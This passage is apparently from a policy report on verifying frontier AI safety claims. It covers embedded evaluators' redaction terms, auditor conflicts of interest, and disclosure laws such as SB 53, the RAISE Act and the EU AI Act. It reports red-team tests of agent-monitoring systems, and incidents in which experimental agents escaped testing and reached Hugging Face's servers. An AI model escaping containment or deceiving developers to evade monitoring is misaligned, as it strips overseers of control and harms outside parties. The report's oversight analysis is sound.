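| Conflicts of interest | So does one whose lead researcher is hoping for a job at the company |
| Limits on working for rivals | The evaluator never learns that a rival's filter misses only 2% |

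Good access terms can let outsiders test systems that customers cannot reach. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents and reported several new weaknesses in March 2026. In October, METR and Redwood Research described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also revealed new weaknesses.

### Promises in September, bargaining in October

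In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response to the companies' offers.

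Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

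This account comes from only two unnamed people, but the companies' replies confirm part of it. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves which methods to use, what to conclude and what to publish. It said it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

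Anthropic's concern about new firms is reasonable, since they may well misread an unfamiliar test. A right to comment would address this and, unlike a right of approval, would not let a company block an accurate report. METR sent a draft of its spring report to the four companies it covered a week before publication. METR says this was notice, not a request for approval, and it made minor edits for accuracy.

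METR published its approach to risk assessments on 14 October. It expects to be able to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day. Сизов (2026) describes them in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a report for a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

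The terms have varied a good deal within one year:

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the company controls | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's spring pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Which unpublished evidence appears | Whether the missing evidence mattered |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic, August to October | Redaction of anything not already public | That Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
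| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, 15 October terms | Redaction in preset categories | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| OpenAI's description of its practice, October | Removal of secret details | That the cuts were large |

Anthropic's November redactions are technically consistent with Amodei's September promise. He promised that evaluators could publish key *findings*, and METR says in the November assessment that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed evidence, which a company can do while keeping that promise to the letter, even if readers are left with only the evaluator's conclusions.

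The November redactions are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement of 15 October, which limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance. In both documents it published on 5 November, METR described a much broader right to redact "any non-public information". The most likely explanation is that METR began that work in August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower terms. Even the narrower terms could cover a lot. If a new model reasoned in long strings of numbers instead of readable words, the people monitoring it would have far less evidence to work with. The terms could cover that fact as information about architecture, yet it is among the first things a reader of a safety claim would want to know.

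The spring pilot is the clearest evidence of the terms Google and Meta will accept. It gave them control over their own unpublished evidence and what METR calls a silent exit option, which let a company leave the pilot without public notice. The terms applied to one report, so neither company has to accept them again. xAI did not take part, and METR does not list it among the developers it has worked with on risk assessments.

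### Could evaluators carry secrets to rivals?

An embedded evaluator may learn which training methods work, what an unreleased model can do and when the company plans to release it. The evaluator may then work with a competitor, or for one. Employees also change jobs, as Bell Labs found, but they don't usually work inside two rivals in the same month. One person with experience of the companies told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Keeping evaluators away from that property therefore can't solve the problem by itself.

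Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed two precautions, one of which is to have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. This might prevent a leak, but an employee who wanted to tell the evaluators about a problem would have to do so in front of a colleague.

The other is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would be expensive in people. Anthropic has given access to six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's website lists 25 technical staff. Teams of six at four companies would take 24 of them. If the bar applied to whole organisations, METR could be inside only one company, and couldn't compare how two developers measure the same risk. Accounting firms don't work under such a bar. In 2024 Ernst & Young audited Apple,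 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, using separate teams. (A company's accounts are less useful to a rival than its training methods, so AI developers have more reason to be nervous than Apple does.)

METR's own precautions are fairly elaborate. Its staff mark documents and message channels with one of six confidentiality levels. They give every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and refer to its developer as "the playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR logs slips and near misses. It also warns new employees about less obvious leaks, since saying which models they can't access can reveal which ones they can, and a bet on a public forecasting site can reveal inside knowledge.

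METR staff can reach most systems only from approved devices, and some documents open only on authorised computers. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year, and outside experts give it continuing feedback. It has a SOC 2 Type I report, for which an accountant examines whether an organisation has suitable security controls on a given date. A Type II report would test whether those controls worked over several months.

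METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, somebody stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and a small nonprofit will find it difficult to match the developers' defences. Anthropic's October terms reduce some of this risk by giving METR's team company laptops and office space, so more of the material can stay on Anthropic's own systems. The drawback is that a company can usually see what people look at on laptops it provides.

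METR's confidentiality rules also bar staff from basing comments about a developer on non-public information, and require them to be able to support any comment with public information alone. A METR researcher alarmed by something non-public at a company could therefore explain why publicly only in an official report, where the company has redaction rights.

### How much access is enough?

How much an auditor needs to see depends on how much it is prepared to take on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, with some access that the public lacks, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. That is enough to catch an honest mistake in a refusal test. Levels 2 and 3 open up more of the company's internal records, staff and practices, so the conclusions depend less on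 the company's word. Level 4 aims for enough confidence to support a treaty between governments, and needs continuous access and methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR went beyond testing one system by interviewing staff and seeing data on computing and headcount. But the work was far below level 4, because Anthropic could decline requests and did cancel the check on how it divides its computing power. A company that was hiding something would presumably have declined the requests that could reveal it.

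The levels describe how sure an auditor can be, not how much a reader can check. An auditor with level 4 access and a strict contract might be certain that a model is dangerous but be allowed to publish only the word "dangerous". EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### The auditor's opinion

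Financial auditing is the usual model for checking records on behalf of people who can't see them. An auditor reads a company's confidential accounts and publishes a short opinion on whether its financial statements are fair. Investors can rely on this opinion without seeing the accounts, partly because companies and auditors work to the same accounting standards, which give the opinion a definite meaning. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that embedded AI evaluators have no agreed standards for what they may see or must report.

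An auditor must also qualify its opinion, or refuse to give one, if a client withholds evidence that could be material. An American public company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it within four business days and disclose certain disagreements, and the former auditor writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. METR's silent exit option, by contrast, allowed an evaluation to end without public notice.

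Anthropic prefers to compare embedded evaluators with the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't tell its examiners to leave. However, METR publishes its findings, while those of bank examiners aren't normally public.

The well-known weakness of financial auditing is that the client pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, roughly half of it for work other than the audit. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but a fee that is small for a firm can still be vital to the office and partners who earn it. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and both firms collapsed soon afterwards.

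In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models are aligned and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Anthropic's investment would average at least $200 million a year, against Accenture revenue of about $70 billion in 2025, so Accenture as a whole doesn't depend on the money. Arthur Andersen as a whole didn't depend on Enron's fees either, yet it approved Enron's misleading accounts.

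Accenture has other ties to Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. A finding that Claude is unsafe would be awkward for a firm that recommends it. In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, Anthropic's first choice, fits that standard poorly. Anthropic conceded part of the problem when it named Accenture, saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, though neither kind of funding exists yet.

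METR's arrangements are better on this point. It is funded by donations, refuses them from employees of frontier developers, and takes nothing from AI companies except free use of their models. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, so offending any one company probably wouldn't threaten its finances.

METR still needs companies to invite it back. In its account of the spring pilot, it writes that the need for good working relationships influenced both the design, such as the silent exit option, and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to encourage comparisons between companies, which customers and regulators would like to have.

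*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a grave danger. If these ties bias evaluators, they would push them towards alarm, whereas dependence on access would push them towards leniency, but the two effects would not necessarily cancel out.

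### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most arguments about who should pay an auditor rest on anecdotes such as Enron, but *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to be audited every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years.

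Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, instead of letting the factory choose, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were made up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to see the real figures.

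The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. The auditors in Gujarat were also measuring smoke from chimneys, which an engineer can do with the right instrument, but no instrument can establish whether an AI developer's risk is "very low".

### What could AI evaluation copy now?

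Repeat measurements look easiest because they need no new law or fund. Anthropic already works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and could let one of them rerun a random sample of another's tests. If an evaluator has misreported 10 of 100 results and a second team reruns 20 of them, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one false result. If only one result is false, the chance is 20%. Rerunning tests works for refusal rates and benchmark scores. For judgments, such as METR's view that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, the nearest equivalent is to have a second evaluator read the same unredacted evidence and reach a conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's.

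Central payment is also feasible. Developers could pay into a common fund and let an independent board hire the evaluators, and Anthropic has already said it would prefer something similar. This would remove the most obvious objection to Accenture. It would do much less for METR, whose problem is access. Unlike Gujarat's factories, which had to let the auditor in, a frontier developer can stop inviting an evaluator it dislikes.

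Random assignment would be harder. There are few qualified evaluators, and a team that studies software agents can't replace one that studies viruses. A company would also object to opening its systems to an evaluator chosen at random. It could approve a panel of evaluators on security grounds and let an outsider draw one for each review, but someone other than the company would need to decide who is on the panel, because the company could fill it with friendly evaluators.

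Accuracy bonuses could work for predictions. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year, and by November 2027 people will be able to see whether one did. A central fund could base part of evaluators' pay on the accuracy of such predictions. But it would have to wait a year to pay that part, and by then the company might have replaced the evaluated model several times.

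The least demanding reform comes from financial auditing. Companies could agree to announce whenever an evaluation ends early or they drop a planned part of it, and let the evaluator publish its own account of why. This gives away no trade secret. METR was able to disclose that Anthropic had abandoned the computing check, so at least one developer has tolerated such disclosure. But some companies might refuse to start an evaluation under this rule. METR let companies leave its pilot without public notice because it wanted four competitors to join voluntarily, and fewer might have joined if leaving could embarrass them.

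## What can the law make companies disclose while protecting trade secrets?

A private evaluator has to bargain for access. A legislature can compel disclosure, and can also decide whether the public, an official or a judge gets to see a company's secrets:

| Legal channel | Who receives the information | What the company may withhold | Who can challenge the withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The public, and a state office for some reports | Trade secrets and security details, with a reason | The state attorney general |
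| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The public, and a state financial regulator | Much the same | The regulator and the attorney general |
| White House accord | The company's own board | Anything, from everyone outside except its auditor | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission; the public gets summaries | Very little from the Commission | The Commission and the EU's courts |
| Securities law | Investors | Facts that would not matter to an investor | The securities regulator and shareholders |
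| Court discovery | The opposing side, often in confidence | Irrelevant or privileged material | A judge |
| Drug approval (United States) | The drug regulator; the public gets its review | Very little from the regulator | The regulator, which can refuse approval |

### California's duty to explain a redaction

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime unsupervised or escapes control. With each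 new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use any.

SB 53 requires a report as soon as a developer makes a new frontier model available to third parties. Calling a release "experimental", as Google did to explain its late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, would therefore not by itself justify a delay. The act exempts giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it, but a company might try to interpret that exception too broadly.

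A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. The attorney general could demand that text in an investigation, but no official receives it automatically. The act gives outsiders no way to appeal a redaction.

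Developers can also easily avoid the duty to justify redactions, because it covers only what they redact from a published document, and the act requires only summaries. A developer could report that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests without mentioning the test questions, the grader or the filter. It would not have to explain these omissions, because it would have redacted nothing.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

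Published frameworks have still given outsiders commitments to hold companies to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The Midas Project could make the accusation without secret evidence, but settling it was harder because OpenAI had both written the ambiguous rule and judged how well the model could work on its own.

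### Reports that only officials see

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Only officials who need the summaries may read them, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. The state can therefore learn about models that the public may not know exist, but it receives only the developer's summary and not the test results.

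Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of the combined reports. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the office may have to leave out much of the detail to keep the summary anonymous.

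The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow the definition of an incident is. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and people are hurt, a catastrophic risk causes harm, or a developer loses control of a model and people are hurt. Nobody seems to have been hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, but it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much their behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe. As with DuPont and PFOA, the company is the first to decide whether it has anything to report.

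### Employees who know what is missing

An employee can tell officials about a finding that the company left out of its summary. Under SB 53, developers may not use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

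SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a hidden test result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, and it doesn't cover outside evaluators because they aren't employees.

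The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from trade secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But a model can be dangerous without its developer breaking any law, and in that case the immunity may not apply.

### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The December 2025 version would have given officials access to unredacted safety protocols and required an independent auditor to check each large developer every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough. She signed amendments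 on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York now requires frameworks and transparency reports identical to those in California, whose rules do not require an audit.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run New York's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the office will have rulemaking authority, an advantage the state kept. The department already supervises banks, so it has experience reading confidential records. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. None of this applies until 1 January 2027.

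Congress could override both laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The White House later proposed that Congress pre-empt state AI laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the proposal as not enacted. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine pre-emption with a duty of care and a power to stop unsafe releases.

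The House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, offers more to outside checkers because it would rely on independent verification organisations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and annual reports to Congress on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would pre-empt state safeguards and gives whistleblowers nowhere to report violations. If it passed in that form, outsiders would gain auditors but could lose California's protection for the employees best placed to tell auditors where to look. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

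In the meantime, the US government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive all their reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

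An auditor that reports to the board can get problems fixed, but readers of a safety claim don't learn what the auditor found unless the company publishes the result. The accord may still have some legal effect, since if a company publicly promises audits and then skips them, a lawyer can use the broken promise as evidence in a consumer-protection case.

### Is forced disclosure a seizure of property?

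Developers can challenge a disclosure law under the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI has challenged on this ground a different California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Its central argument is that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticides, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that a company had no claim over safety data it submitted after Congress had made clear that the government could publish it. Monsanto had chosen to submit the data in exchange for permission to sell its product. If the government has promised secrecy, however, publishing the data may be a taking of property. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that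 could have made cigarette makers' ingredient lists public, because the companies would have lost valuable recipes.

These cases suggest that a legislature has more freedom to require disclosure if it asks for test results rather than details of how a product is made, and if it announces the rule before companies submit anything. A refusal rate is similar to Monsanto's safety data, while the design of a safety filter is more like a list of ingredients. An outsider may need both to tell whether the filter works on disguised requests.

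### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act lets companies keep much less secret from officials. It protects trade secrets mainly by requiring the officials who receive them to keep them confidential. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such risk. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

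The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and this access may include source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, their unredacted safety framework and a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. If a serious cybersecurity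 breach involves the model, they must submit a first report within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

The public gets only summaries of the framework and the model reports, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can leave commercially sensitive material out of these summaries. Someone who wants more can request documents from the Commission and go to court if it refuses. Similar requests sometimes succeed for medicines. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report over the objections of its owner, PTC Therapeutics, which had not shown concretely how publication would harm it. A request for an AI model report would be harder to win, especially during an investigation, because the Commission can withhold documents if releasing them would undermine the investigation.

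The Commission may soon open such investigations. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the tests in which the agents escaped. The act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. Although the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI had meant to keep them inside the laboratory.

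The Commission has a better argument if the experimental model was a version of one already on sale. The provider's duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, and the code calls for assessment throughout development. On that view, a company that can't contain a model in testing has breached a duty it already had. No one has yet brought the question to court. If the courts decide that the exemption applies, the Commission's powers would be weakest over unreleased models.

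### Telling investors

Securities law makes misleading investors expensive, though it doesn't require a company to be safe. When an American company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement called an S-1. If the statement contains a material falsehood once it takes effect, or leaves out a fact it needed to include, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and they lost 10% of their value when the truth came out, buyers could claim up to $5 billion, less any part of the fall the company could trace to other causes. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53 for one false statement is $1 million.

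That may explain why Anthropic kept revising what it told investors about its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its amendment of 10 November relied on expectations for future models. Courts treat an expectation as an opinion, but under *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about a registration statement, an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut its basis. An investor who sued over the amendment would ask for the forecasts behind it, probably including some of the material Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment. Judges usually don't allow such requests until they have decided the case should proceed.

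A securities filing has to contain what a reasonable investor would want to know, which may leave out details that matter to a biologist. A general warning can protect the company without giving readers much information about its models. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but readers can't use that warning to check a model's refusal rate.

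Securities disclosure rules also cover companies unevenly. OpenAI has put off its initial public offering, so it has no S-1, though general anti-fraud rules apply to its private fundraising. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its finances every quarter, but it earns so much from advertising that a failed Gemini safety test might not matter to its investors.

### What a court can pry open

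In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath. Robert Bilott got DuPont's files through this process, called discovery. OpenAI may soon face it in California, where the attorney general sued on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges, but has not yet proved, that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

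To show that OpenAI misled people, the state will want to compare the company's public assurances with what employees knew at the time. The relevant evidence is alerts, messages, decisions to let tests continue and known flaws in the test environment. OpenAI's August report described some of this, but the company chose what to include.

If OpenAI objects in California that documents contain trade secrets, it must show that they do. The state must then show that it reasonably needs the documents to prove its case. If the judge agrees with the state, the judge can order OpenAI to hand them over under a protective order, which limits who may read them. None of the other AI channels described so far routinely lets an opponent with its own experts challenge a particular secrecy claim before a neutral decision-maker.

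The public may still see very little. Documents the parties exchange are not public unless someone files them with the court, and even then a judge can seal them if an overriding interest justifies it. The case may also take years, or settle before much comes out.

Several nonprofits, led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, on 12 November. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites break-ins by several companies' models, so discovery could cover all five companies. But private groups in California, unlike the attorney general, must show that the conduct cost them money or property, for instance because they diverted staff to respond to it. If they can't, the case may end before they have read any internal documents.

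A settlement can give outsiders more information than a court trial. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children. The company settled within three months for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its drug trials online. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski used those summaries to examine Avandia, the company's diabetes drug. They pooled 42 trials and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack among patients taking it, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 98%.

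GlaxoSmithKline had given the FDA its own similar analysis in 2006, but the public heard no warning until Nissen and Wolski published theirs. The danger was perhaps smaller than they feared, since a later re-examination of a large trial did not confirm it, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. Either way, giving officials the full data had not been enough to start a public debate about the drug's safety.

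### Could an AI regulator work like a drug regulator?

The FDA, the American drug regulator, can require full data because a company can't sell a new drug without its approval. The company submits its trial results, including data on individual patients, and the agency's own statisticians and doctors reanalyse them. If the FDA approves the drug, it publishes their reviews after removing trade secrets such as manufacturing details. Readers can then see what reviewers with access to the full data concluded, along with enough numbers to challenge those conclusions. The comparison of published and unpublished antidepressant trials was possible only because of these reviews.

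For decades the FDA published its reviews of approved drugs but kept its reasons for rejecting others confidential. It began releasing rejection letters on a large scale only in 2025. The review process is also slow compared with the pace of AI development, since a standard review takes about ten months after the agency accepts the application.

No AI regulator has both the FDA's powers and its staff. The Commission comes closest on powers, though companies don't need its approval before they release a model. Its AI Office had around 125 people in 2025, and only some of them worked on the safety of general-purpose models. The FDA employs thousands on drugs alone. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested many leading models, but only with the companies' permission. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly plans for disasters such as earthquakes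 and wildfires.

An executive order in June 2026 gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American federal testing body, a larger role, but the Center had no money for that role unless Congress provided it, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. A House draft would have provided $300 million over three years. In August the White House reviewed a framework that lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, with protection for their intellectual property (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The threshold that determines which models the framework covers is classified.

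A regulator would need about 72 reviewers to assess five subjects at each of six companies four times a year. This assumes that each assessment takes as much work as METR's assessment of one subject at Anthropic, which took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 0.6 of a working year. At $500,000 each, including overheads, the reviewers would cost $36 million a year, well within the $100 million a year in the House draft. (The FDA covers much of its own cost with fees, charging about $4.7 million for a new drug application with clinical data in 2026.) Hiring 72 qualified people would be harder than paying them, because developers want the same people and can offer them shares.

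Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the detailed work to private auditors, who would give full reports to a company's board and sometimes to regulators, and redacted ones to everyone else. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. This arrangement needs fewer civil servants, but someone in government still has to read the unredacted reports and notice when an auditor has been too lenient.

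The European AI Office already receives unredacted reports from companies that signed the code of practice, and the Commission can demand more evidence when a report seems inadequate. The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, but the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its reviews of these reports. The Commission could probably publish them without a new law if it left out the confidential parts.

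## Can a safety claim be checked without revealing the secret behind it?

Auditors and officials have to see a secret before they can check it, and everyone else then has to trust them. Some technical methods reduce that need for trust. Four of them suit AI safety claims:

| Method | What stays secret | What outsiders learn | What people have used it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment and random sampling | Every record outside the sample | Whether anyone changed the records, and roughly how many contain problems | Public logs of website certificates |
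| Secure hardware | The model and the test questions | The score | A small Gemini model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model | Whether a particular model wrote a particular reply | A 400-billion-parameter open model |
| Structured access | The model or its training data | The answers to approved queries | Social media data and an unpublished training dataset |

### A fingerprint published in advance

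A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, usually 64 characters long. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a test plan in March, keep the plan secret, and reveal it in June. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint to confirm the plan hasn't changed. Cryptographers call this method a commitment, and it takes almost no time or money.

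The developer should add a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, if the file says only "refusal rate: 99.0%", an outsider could fingerprint all 1,001 possible rates and see which one matches.

A developer that commits to a plan with 20 tests can't later present the best five as the whole set. But it could commit to ten plans and reveal only the one that made its model look best. To prevent this, an outside body would need to keep a numbered list of every commitment, much as the FDA's files listed every antidepressant trial.

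One fingerprint can cover thousands of records. The developer fingerprints each record, then each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one fingerprint is left. To show that a record was in a set of 10,000, the developer reveals that record and 14 of the other fingerprints, which take up less than half a kilobyte, and keeps the other 9,999 records secret.

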